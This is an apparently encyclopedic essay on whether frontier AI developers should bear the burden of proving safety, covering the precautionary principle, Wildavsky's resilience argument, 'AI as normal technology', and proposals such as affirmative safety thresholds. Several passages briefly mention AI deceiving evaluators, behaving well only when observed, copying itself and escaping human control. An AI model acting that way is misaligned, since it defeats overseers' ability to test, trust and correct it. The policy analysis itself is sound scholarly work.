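# Government overregulation of technology and the burden of proof on AI developers

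## What it means to place a burden of proof on someone who builds a technology

Governments generally either let people build and sell a new technology and step in once it has done harm, or forbid it until somebody has shown that it is safe enough. They mostly treat furniture and software the first way, and medicines and nuclear reactors the second. The two approaches put the burden of proof on different parties. Whoever bears this burden has to supply convincing evidence, and loses if the evidence falls short. People now dispute whether the companies that build the most capable AI models should bear it. The dispute divides many people who agree that governments have overregulated nuclear power and medicines.

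Suppose a company has trained a new model. Its staff tested the model for a few weeks and found nothing alarming, but nobody outside the company has examined it, and nobody knows whether it would give real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. In a country where technology goes ahead by default, the company releases the model, and an official who worries about it has to find evidence of danger while customers keep using it. In a country where technology waits by default, the company has to find evidence of safety before customers can use the model. The evidence is the same in both countries, and only the rule for what happens while the risk is unknown differs.

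Researchers and lawmakers call such models frontier AI. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from a broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" means the definition covers a model before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. To identify candidates, they suggest starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation, and they concede that their definition is too imprecise for a law. Few organisations can afford training on that scale. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States,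 and DeepSeek and several other firms in China.

### Evidence, standard, judge and default

The claim that developers should bear the burden of proof specifies only who has to produce the evidence. A complete policy must also specify how strong the evidence must be, who decides whether it is strong enough, and what happens if nobody does anything.

Existing law is mixed on who must produce the evidence. Some countries require prior approval for certain products, so nobody may sell them until an authority has accepted evidence about them. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes these countries as treating the product as dangerous until businesses have done the scientific work to show otherwise. Where no such procedure exists, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. Even in the EU, consumers must in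 most cases show that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the official summary of EU policy. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions.

The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be, can matter more than who bears the burden. As the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein remarked in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), everything depends on what the party with the burden must show. A developer could easily meet a requirement to report a month of testing without a serious incident, but could not prove that no user could ever cause a disaster. A rule that puts the burden on the state can therefore be stricter than one that puts it on the developer, because an agency that may halt a release on reasonable suspicion has more power than one that must accept any competent test report.

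Someone then has to judge the evidence, whether that is the developer, an independent evaluator, a government agency or a court. No amount of data removes the need for a judge, because even a good safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) leaves open what counts as "enough". The European Commission called choosing an acceptable level of risk an eminently political responsibility. If a developer judges its own evidence, it may formally bear the burden of proof but be constrained very little by it.

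The default is what happens when nobody has shown anything. It usually goes along with the burden of proof, but the two can be separated. Suppose a law requires a developer to file its test results and lets it release the model after ninety days unless an agency objects. The developer has to produce evidence, but if an understaffed agency never reviews it, the agency has in effect approved the release. Under a prior approval law, the same inaction would amount to a ban. Trade law contains the reverse combination, in which a product can be kept off the market while the government gathers the evidence. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, which the Commission discusses, lets a country restrict a product provisionally when the science is insufficient, but requires the country to seek the missing information and review the restriction within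 a reasonable time.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, lets developers proceed by default but gives them a financial reason to look for dangers first. Supporters of permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technologies by default and acting only on demonstrated harm, can therefore favour substantial testing.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Whoever decides on thin evidence will sometimes be wrong, and there are two ways to be wrong.

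| | The technology is in fact safe | The technology is in fact harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow it** | Correct: people get the benefits | Missed danger: people suffer the harm |
| **Restrict it** | False alarm: people lose the benefits | Correct: people escape the harm |

With the evidence fixed, a regulator can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. In an invented example, a regulator has a hundred models, of which ninety are safe and ten dangerous, and a test that gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Dangerous models tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. If she holds back every model that scores 8 or more, she might stop five of the dangerous models and four of the safe ones, which leaves five missed dangers and four false alarms. If she lowers the threshold to 5, she might stop nine of the dangerous models and thirty of the safe ones. That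 would mean four fewer missed dangers and twenty-six more false alarms.

Whether she has done well depends on what each error costs. In this example the lower bar is worth having if a missed danger is more than six and a half times as bad as a false alarm. The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that a model is harmful, *H* the loss if the company releases a harmful model, and *B* the benefit that people lose if a safe one stays locked up. Releasing has an expected loss of *pH*, and holding back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Holding back is the better choice when

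*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the two losses are equal, the regulator should hold the model back only when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If the harm would be ninety-nine times as large as the benefit, a probability of harm just above one per cent is enough to justify holding it back. I think much of the argument about who should bear the burden for AI is about the probability of harm, the size of the harm and the size of the benefit. People who agree on the formula can still strongly disagree about what to do because they put very different numbers into it.

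Many people would hold back sooner than the formula recommends. In Sunstein's example, people choose between a sure loss of $20 and a one per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble has the smaller expected loss, $19.80, but most people take the sure loss, for the same reason that they buy insurance. He thinks people also discount false alarms for a less defensible reason, which is that they feel a loss from the status quo more keenly than a gain that never arrives. His standard example is the "drug lag", in which long testing before sale protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from others, who are much harder to see.

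Better evidence could ease the trade-off, because a test that separated the two groups more cleanly would let the regulator make fewer errors of both kinds. This is a reason to put the burden on developers that doesn't depend on caution. Sunstein attributes it to the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who argued that the proponent of an activity is best able to generate the information. Wiener also saw a danger of overregulation in placing the burden there. The developer who knows the most about its model also has the most to gain from a flattering test, so the question of who should judge the evidence remains.

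### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The best-known attempt to write a rule for such cases is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread through international agreements. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition, and Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counted at least twenty incompatible ones.

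Governments adopted the weak form of the precautionary principle in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Few people object to this limited rule, which leaves open who must prove what. Sunstein regards it as a truism that is useful mainly against interest groups that demand certainty before any regulation.

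Strong forms of the precautionary principle go back at least to 1982, when, as Sunstein notes, the United Nations' World Charter for Nature urged that activities not proceed unless their potential harm is fully understood. A version that explicitly mentions the burden of proof came in January 1998, when 32 scientists, activists, scholars and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, reproduced in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible harm, and has no cost-effectiveness test. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public. The participants objected that existing methods gave new products the benefit of the doubt and, when something went wrong,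 left victims with the difficult task of proving the cause. A handbook for advocates, which California's environmental agency included among its documents (CalEPA, 2003), makes the same complaint that hazardous products are treated as "innocent until proven guilty".

The Wingspread signatories specified who bears the burden of proof, but not the standard of proof or what happens if it isn't met. Sunstein borrows a classification from the legal scholar Richard Stewart that includes two strong versions of the precautionary principle with different defaults. In one, an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm must use the best available safeguards unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk". In the other, the authorities prohibit the activity unless its supporters show the same thing. The burden and the standard are the same in both, but if supporters can't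 meet them, the activity goes ahead with expensive precautions under the first version and stops under the second.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including regulation. He takes it to require regulation wherever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. But regulation can create such risks too. A ban on nuclear power may push a country towards coal. A ban on asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes, some of which cause cancer. In 2001 the US government was weighing a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and save between five and about a hundred lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close local water systems and send people to private wells with more arsenic.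 Because each regulation creates a plausible risk of its own, the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates", as Sunstein later wrote. He thinks people find it workable because they look at only some of the risks.

This is a powerful objection to the principle as a general guide to what is safest, but it has less force against a burden of proof as a legal rule. If a law bars a new drug until its maker has shown that it is safe, an official knows exactly what to do. The rule is this clear because it ignores the harm of waiting, or leaves the legislature to weigh that harm once in advance. Sunstein's examples show that such a law needs a justification that takes into account the people it harms. "Better safe than sorry" can't be that justification, because waiting can harm people too.

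A common reply is to limit the strong form to catastrophes. Sunstein himself goes some way in this direction in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which defends special precautions against worst cases where catastrophe is possible. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, he says regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent the harm later. Limiting the principle lets it guide decisions when only one course of action could end in catastrophe, because ordinary losses from delay no longer trigger it and it stops condemning both choices. It still fails if the alternative could also end in catastrophe, and somebody still has to decide how plausible a catastrophe must be before it counts.

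### The Collingridge dilemma

The evidence discussed so far could be obtained with enough effort, but evidence about a new technology may not exist yet. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made this problem the centre of his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Avoiding a technology's bad effects requires knowing what they will be and being able to change the technology, and he thought people could rarely do both at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its effects to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). By then firms have invested, customers have changed their habits, and both will resist giving up what they have.

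Both sides of the burden-of-proof dispute can base an argument on timing. If the state has to prove danger, it will tend to succeed only after the technology has become hard to remove. If the developer has to prove safety before the technology is widely used, it may need evidence that only wide use can produce, in which case the requirement amounts to a ban.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open, so that society doesn't come to depend on one, and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when people make mistakes with them. Above all, he wanted decisions that people could correct. Industrial countries have also done better than the dilemma alone suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, reports that they have managed many technological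 risks well over recent decades, often by catching up late, as when they put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. That worked because engineers already understood how exhaust does harm, and because the damage built up slowly enough to leave time to correct it.

The same article places AI in a harder group of technologies, those so diffuse and loosely defined that a rule may hit the wrong target or be easy to sidestep. Anderljung and colleagues see both problems of the dilemma in AI. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, so early knowledge is poor, and capabilities can spread quickly once a model is out, so late control is poor too. The degree of control depends partly on how the model is released. A company that runs a model on its own servers can later withdraw it or add safeguards, but one that publishes the model's files for download cannot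 get them back. On Collingridge's reasoning, publishing the files should therefore need stronger evidence than hosting the same model.

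## The case for letting developers proceed until harm is shown

People who want developers to proceed by default start from one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development. They conclude that society can learn those effects only by using the technology, so requiring proof of safety first prevents people from getting that proof.

The fullest defence of permissionless innovation is Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology in advance. He writes in a later book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2025), that innovators should generally be "considered innocent until proven guilty". Environmental advocates had already used the same phrase to complain about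 hazardous products.

He doesn't rule out government action, but his standards for it aren't quite consistent. In one passage he asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". In another he allows precaution when the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and cites uranium and bazookas as things governments rightly restrict. The first standard would make a government wait until a model had hurt someone, while the second would let it act sooner, but only against a highly probable harm. Even the second is much stricter than comparing expected losses, which can justify holding a model back at a one per cent risk if the harm is large enough. Anyone who supports it needs a reason to give small probabilities of catastrophe little weight.

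Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the most prominent recent statement of this position at a San Francisco conference in September 2026, when he said the industry needs no new laws or regulations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. Earlier on the same stage, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, had argued that the industry should slow down. RBC-Ukraine's *Закони не потрібні* ("Laws are not needed") gives Huang's reasons. He considers safety an engineering problem, expects the market to punish companies that sell unsafe products, and thinks product-liability law already covers the risks. He also believes a company that isn't confident in its product's safety should keep it off the market.

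Huang wants developers to establish that a model is safe, but he wants them to judge the evidence themselves. He had been less categorical in June, when Fortune (2026) reported him saying that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards. Nvidia sells more chips the faster AI spreads, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

### Anticipation and resilience

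Much of the theory behind this view comes from *Searching for Safety* (1988) by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. He contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, as when a government bars a drug until its maker has proved it safe. Resilience means being able to cope with dangers once they appear, including those nobody predicted. One of his examples is a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases. *Carrying the Fire*, Hidden Cove's essay about the book, quotes him calling the two approaches "trial and error, and trial without error".

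According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, anticipation requires officials to know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight but a lot of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and organisation, which people can use to deal with whatever problem arises. Suppose a government expects the next epidemic to come from poultry and closes live-bird markets. If the virus comes from somewhere else, the closures do nothing to stop it, while laboratories and spare hospital beds would have helped in either case.

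Wildavsky thought modern societies put too much effort into anticipating harm. He borrowed an analogy from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in stable, mild climates were less able to absorb sudden extremes than populations in harsh, variable ones. Wildavsky inferred that suppressing disturbances can leave a society less able to handle a shock. The analogy is uncomfortable because an animal population can recover well even if many of the animals die, but a government has to care about individuals.

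His other main argument was that "richer is safer". Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old manufacturing worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, a safety rule that makes people poorer can cause deaths. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, takes from Wildavsky the test that a safety rule must save more people than it kills. But income and health are correlated for several reasons, and wealth also pays for anticipation. Wildavsky pointed out that the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. California was richer and had also required builders to prepare for earthquakes since the 1930s.

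Wildavsky accepted that resilience has limits. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, describe a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. They say people would then need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Wildavsky was slow to see such cases in practice. In a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that it refuted his thesis, since accidents show that "risk is part of life". The country did recover from Three Mile Island. But if an argument treats every recoverable accident as normal, only an unrecoverable one can refute it, and by then it is too late to prevent the harm.

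### Why regulators might overshoot

Wildavsky's warnings matter more if regulators can't reliably pick out the dangers worth preventing. Supporters of permissionless innovation give several reasons to expect regulators to restrict too much.

Officials take the blame for harm that people can see, but the victims of a drug lag are hard to see. In the earlier example of a hundred models, the lower threshold for holding models back was worth having only if a missed danger was more than six and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose the public thinks it is five times as bad, but a missed danger would end the regulator's career and a false alarm would have no consequences for her. She will choose the lower threshold, which will leave the public worse off.

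An agency with these incentives should tighten its rules after every scandal and seldom loosen them after a harmful delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved faster on AIDS drugs after patients protested in the late 1980s, which is evidence against the theory, though those patients had made themselves unusually visible. AI companies are also visible. Thierer quotes a congressman's remark that "the future has no lobbyists", but TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* describes Huang meeting lawmakers to criticise state AI rules. Officials who restrict a leading AI model will hear about the lost benefits from its developer, so they could face pressure to loosen rules as well as to tighten them.

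Rules also tend to accumulate. Legislators add one after an accident, and later hardly anyone has a strong reason to remove it. Established firms have already paid to comply, and whoever repeals the rule will take the blame for the next accident. If this explanation is right, the number of rules should keep growing even in industries that are becoming safer, and rules should outlast the hazards that prompted them. Large repeals are evidence against it, and they do happen. In 1978 the US Congress voted to end federal control of airline fares and routes, although it kept the safety rules. Huang worries that AI rules will pile up across the states, and he told lawmakers that state-by-state regulation would "drag this industry into a halt".

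Compliance costs that don't depend on a firm's size fall hardest on small firms. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Such a rule should therefore lead small firms to leave the market or sell themselves to larger ones. If their market share held steady, or if exemptions for small firms worked, the objection would be much weaker. It is also weaker for a rule that covers only frontier models, because few companies can afford to train one. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if the rule stopped larger developers from publishing models that start-ups build on.

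A central authority also lacks knowledge that is scattered among the people who use a technology. A nurse may discover that a program fails on a certain kind of patient, and an accountant may find a use for it that its maker never imagined. Wildavsky described anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", and no such mind has all of this information. Early rules are therefore likely to target dangers that turn out to be minor and miss the serious ones. But a central body sometimes knows more than any individual user. If a drug causes a heart problem in one patient in ten thousand, no single doctor will notice, but an agency that collects reports from every hospital might. Such cases are a reason not to rely on users alone to find dangers, though they support collecting reports more than requiring permission.

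Finally, established firms help write the rules. Thierer thinks incumbents exploit fears about new technologies to protect older ones, and points to the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He used the economist Bruce Yandle's image of an alliance between Baptists, who sincerely want to ban alcohol, and bootleggers, who want the ban because they profit from it. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who would gain from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors.

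If he is right, leading developers should support licensing and smaller rivals should oppose it. If leading firms fought rules that would shut out their rivals, that would be evidence against him. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic called for the large AI companies to set joint safety standards and Cohere, a smaller developer, objected. That fits the prediction, but it would also fit if Anthropic were simply worried. The companies would also be setting these standards themselves. If incumbents can bend public rules in their favour, they can bend private ones too, which is a problem for Thierer's recommendation of voluntary self-regulation.

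Even if all of these mechanisms operate, they don't determine who should bear the burden of proof. A legislature that thinks its regulator is too cautious could keep the burden on developers and lower the standard of proof, or treat a model as approved if the agency misses a deadline. The case for moving the burden to the state is stronger if the bias toward caution is large and hard to correct. Economists have tried to measure the losses it causes in nuclear power, medicines and data protection.

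### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply an idea like Wildavsky's to AI in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society over decades. They still consider it important, putting it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

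Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of a method from its use. A better model changes little until somebody builds a product with it and organisations rearrange their work around that product. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could extend their road trials only as safety allowed. A commercial program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

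The sepsis program is a good example of why supporters of this approach distrust evidence from before deployment, but patients were put at risk before its flaws were discovered. The example supports trial and error only if hospitals start small and check the results.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, and that the best defences are usually outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud without blocking honest users. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on screening and on controlling dangerous materials and equipment.

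They therefore oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build models or banning their publication. The knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Restrictions would also leave more of the economy dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect everybody, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only staff at licensed companies would have the access needed for safety research.

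Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the calculation that would justify precaution against an improbable catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but no comparable record exists for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle would put the burden of proof on the state even if delay did no harm. But it is harder to apply when third parties are at risk. If a released model might help someone start an epidemic, people who reasonably object to that risk have to bear it too. The probability of a catastrophe could also be large enough to matter even if nobody can estimate it well.

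The essay still supports some regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation false, and say that society "can and must" regulate new uses with serious consequences. They reject Huang's faith in the market, at least as a general rule. Companies raced to cut corners on safety in meatpacking, mining and steamboats because customers and workers couldn't judge the danger and the companies didn't pay for the harm. Regulation ended those races by making the companies pay. Narayanan and Kapoor also want transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. If the state has to prove danger, those laws would give it a much better chance of doing so, because developers would have to hand over some of the evidence.

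Critics have attacked the premise more than the recommendations. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Its author thinks the policy conclusions may still be correct, because defenders need powerful AI as much as attackers do. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell says the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

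Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong. They sort resilience measures by whether each would help in any future, and concede that some, such as encouraging the open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing even these, cautiously, while better preparing governments to change course. But open release is hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a published model.

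### What supporters would use instead of prior approval

Most supporters want courts to handle much of what a licensing agency would otherwise do. Thierer prefers enforcing existing law, especially the common law that judges develop case by case, together with education, social pressure and voluntary standards. Thierer's short brief on the same subject adds property rights, contracts and free trade. If a patient is harmed by a model's negligent medical advice, the patient sues, the court decides who was at fault, and other developers adjust, so nobody has to predict the accident. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability works better for AI than precaution does, but they see limits, chiefly that it is hard to prove what caused a harm and that liability may deter useful development.

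One argument for letting developers proceed until harm is shown is that competition rewards careful companies. Self-driving cars are the best example in *AI as Normal Technology*. Waymo had a reputation for caution and came to lead on safety, while Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results and planned to close in 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor say Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, so a regulator deserves some of the credit. They think market pressure was too weak in social media, because nobody could easily trace a teenager's distress to a recommendation algorithm and the companies' reputations therefore suffered little.

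Sector rules regulate what people do with AI. The FDA already supervises medical devices, and aviation authorities hold AI to their existing safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one. They also think the law should generally focus on use, partly because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every setting in which customers will use it. This approach leaves a gap where no sector regulator is in charge, for example when an anonymous user asks a model for help with a cyberattack.

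### Whether errors can be corrected

Letting developers proceed until harm is shown makes sense only if people can correct mistakes after making them. Somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the technology, and change or withdraw the technology before the damage becomes too great. Faulty brakes meet these conditions, since crashes are visible, investigators can examine the car, and the manufacturer can recall it. Supporters largely accept that the argument fails when these conditions aren't met. Wildavsky made an exception for disasters from which a society couldn't recover, and Thierer made one for catastrophes. People therefore disagree less about the principle than about whether the exception applies to frontier AI.

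Trial and error also requires trials to be small and separate. Wildavsky imagined many people experimenting in different ways, so that the rest could learn from one person's failure. If hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, an error can reach all of them before anybody has learned from it. Competition would help by making the models more varied, which is one reason to worry about rules that reduce the number of developers.

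For AI, this position also depends on capabilities spreading slowly enough for defences to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor have decent historical grounds for expecting hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly. Their evidence is much weaker for criminals, who don't have safety departments or factories to redesign. Harm from a model that its developer was still testing would be a more direct problem for their argument, because slow adoption offers no protection against it.

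## The case for making AI developers show safety first

People who want AI developers to show safety first think frontier AI may fall under the exception that even Wildavsky and Thierer allowed, and that waiting to find out is dangerous. They would therefore require developers to provide evidence before taking the risk. They don't all agree on what the evidence must show or which step must wait for it.

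### What developers would have to show, and when

The idea predates ChatGPT, appearing in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which places the burden on developers both at deployment and for as long as the system runs. In an April 2023 forum post, *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash Wasil applied the idea to the testing of new models. Some people were treating a model as safe to release if an outside team had tested it and found nothing wrong. Wasil thought this was backwards because the possible harm is far larger than the benefit of having AI a few years sooner, and because tests may miss dangerous capabilities, especially if a model behaves differently during testing. He added that outside testers have less money, expertise and access than the company whose model they test. He wanted something closer to the FDA's approval system for drugs.

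Three months later, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches must all show that their products meet set criteria before deploying or selling them. Russell (2023) added in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, "If that's not possible, so be it." For AI, he proposed criteria that would bar a system from copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people, and would require its provider to include a shutdown mechanism that demonstrably works. Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would stop only the systems that threaten human existence. Meeting his criteria would be necessary for safety but wouldn't guarantee it.

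Twenty-five researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made the most prominent academic statement of this case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which the journal *Science* published in 2024. The paper rejects treating powerful future systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". It argues that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, and that governments may not build up enough expertise to find the dangers themselves. Developers should therefore make safety cases, it says, which government experts and outside auditors would check. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into a system of risk limits.

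The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, has the widest support. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the *AI Safety Newsletter* covered it.

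| | What must be shown | Who judges | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil's post | A finished model is safe | A government body, or one it approves | Release |
| Russell | The system meets specified safety criteria | A new federal agency | Deployment or sale |
| Bengio and colleagues | The developer's plans keep risks within acceptable limits | Governments, with experts and outside auditors | High-risk actions, which can include training |
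| Wasil and colleagues | Development and deployment keep each listed risk below a threshold | The regulator that sets the thresholds | Development and deployment |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | People can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public supports it | Scientists and the public | Development |

None of these proposals treats a company's internal use of a model as a separate step. A rule that applies only at release would let a company run an unapproved model on its own computers, where it could still escape control or be stolen. Wasil noted that a full system would also need checks before training, but left them out of his post. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) goes further and proposes prohibiting training above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer first gives evidence of safety. Before training there is no model to test,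 so the evidence would have to come from smaller models, the developer's security and its plans for stopping. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts don't yet know how to show safety in this sense, which is why critics call the demand a ban.

The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Russell, quoted in Hardin's announcement, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in *Asia Times*, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. It would work as a ban for as long as scientists disagreed about safety, and no single developer could end it by producing good evidence about its own system. The statement also requires public support, which goes beyond a burden of proof, because a system that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public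 didn't want it.

### Risk thresholds and the evidence for meeting them

*Affirmative safety* gives the fullest account of how a burden of proof on developers might work. The regulator lists the kinds of harm that concern society and sets the highest acceptable probability for each. The developer then has to show that its activities keep each risk below that level. Wasil and colleagues borrow this structure from nuclear regulation, where a reactor's designer must show that serious damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Their illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

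The developer can draw on several kinds of evidence, including how the model behaves when experts try to make it do something dangerous. A model might behave well only when observed, so Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about its internal workings. They suggest a trial with a hundred models that give identical answers, some of which have learned to ignore instructions when the evaluator seems inattentive. The developer would have to identify those by examining the models' internals. Evidence can also come from how the developer trained the model and from the company itself, such as whether it can keep thieves from copying the model, whether staff raise concerns, and how quickly it could shut the model down.

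Under this division of labour, a public authority chooses the acceptable level of risk, and the developer, which has the most information, does the factual work. The regulator must still set the standard of proof, which is how confident it has to be that the risk is below the threshold. The illustrative thresholds also don't specify whether they apply to each model or to all models together. If 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, a hundred models together could carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

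The numbers are also very strict. By the earlier formula, refusing a model whose risk is just above 1 in 100,000 makes sense only if the harm would be about 100,000 times the benefit lost by waiting. For a harm of $10 trillion, that benefit would be $100 million, and a few months without a leading model could easily cost its users more than that. The threshold is easier to defend for a harm such as human extinction, which most people would value at far more than $10 trillion. Wasil and colleagues offer their figures only as examples, but any regulator who adopted them would be judging that the harm is about 100,000 times the lost benefit.

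### Why the developer should carry the burden

One reason, which Wiener gives, is that the developer is best able to produce the evidence. Bengio and colleagues want safety cases partly because these would use developers' long experience with their own systems. But developers may not know much either. Russell told the senators that the internal principles of large language models remain a mystery even to the people who build them. Developers' better access to evidence is therefore a good reason to make them test their models and hand over the results, but a weaker reason to stop a model when the results are inconclusive, because a government could demand the information and still let the model go ahead by default.

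Developers also keep much of the gain while other people bear much of the risk. An opinion piece published in autumn 2026 by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, connects this to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can't lose more than they invested. The writer argues that the rule is fair only if regulation or insurance covers the harm a company can do to others, and that the public bears the risk of an AI catastrophe "without ever having been asked". But outsiders also benefit. A patient cured by a drug that a model helped to design may never pay the model's developer anything. A company that ignores these effects on others could therefore release a useful model too late as well as a dangerous one too soon. The argument holds only if the harm to outsiders is larger than the benefit to them, as it plausibly is for a pandemic or a loss of control.

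Supporters also point out that this is normal practice for hazardous products. Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear power and infants' cribs, and Bengio and colleagues cite aviation, medical devices and defence software. Russell remarked that about 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year, even though each needs about ten permits. These precedents show that firms can operate under a burden of proof, but not that regulators set it at the right level, which many people doubt for nuclear power and medicines. AI developers also lack the engineering knowledge behind some of these rules. A reactor builder can follow an accepted design with known safety properties, but Russell said there was no such template for AI. He said that if existing methods of making models safer were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

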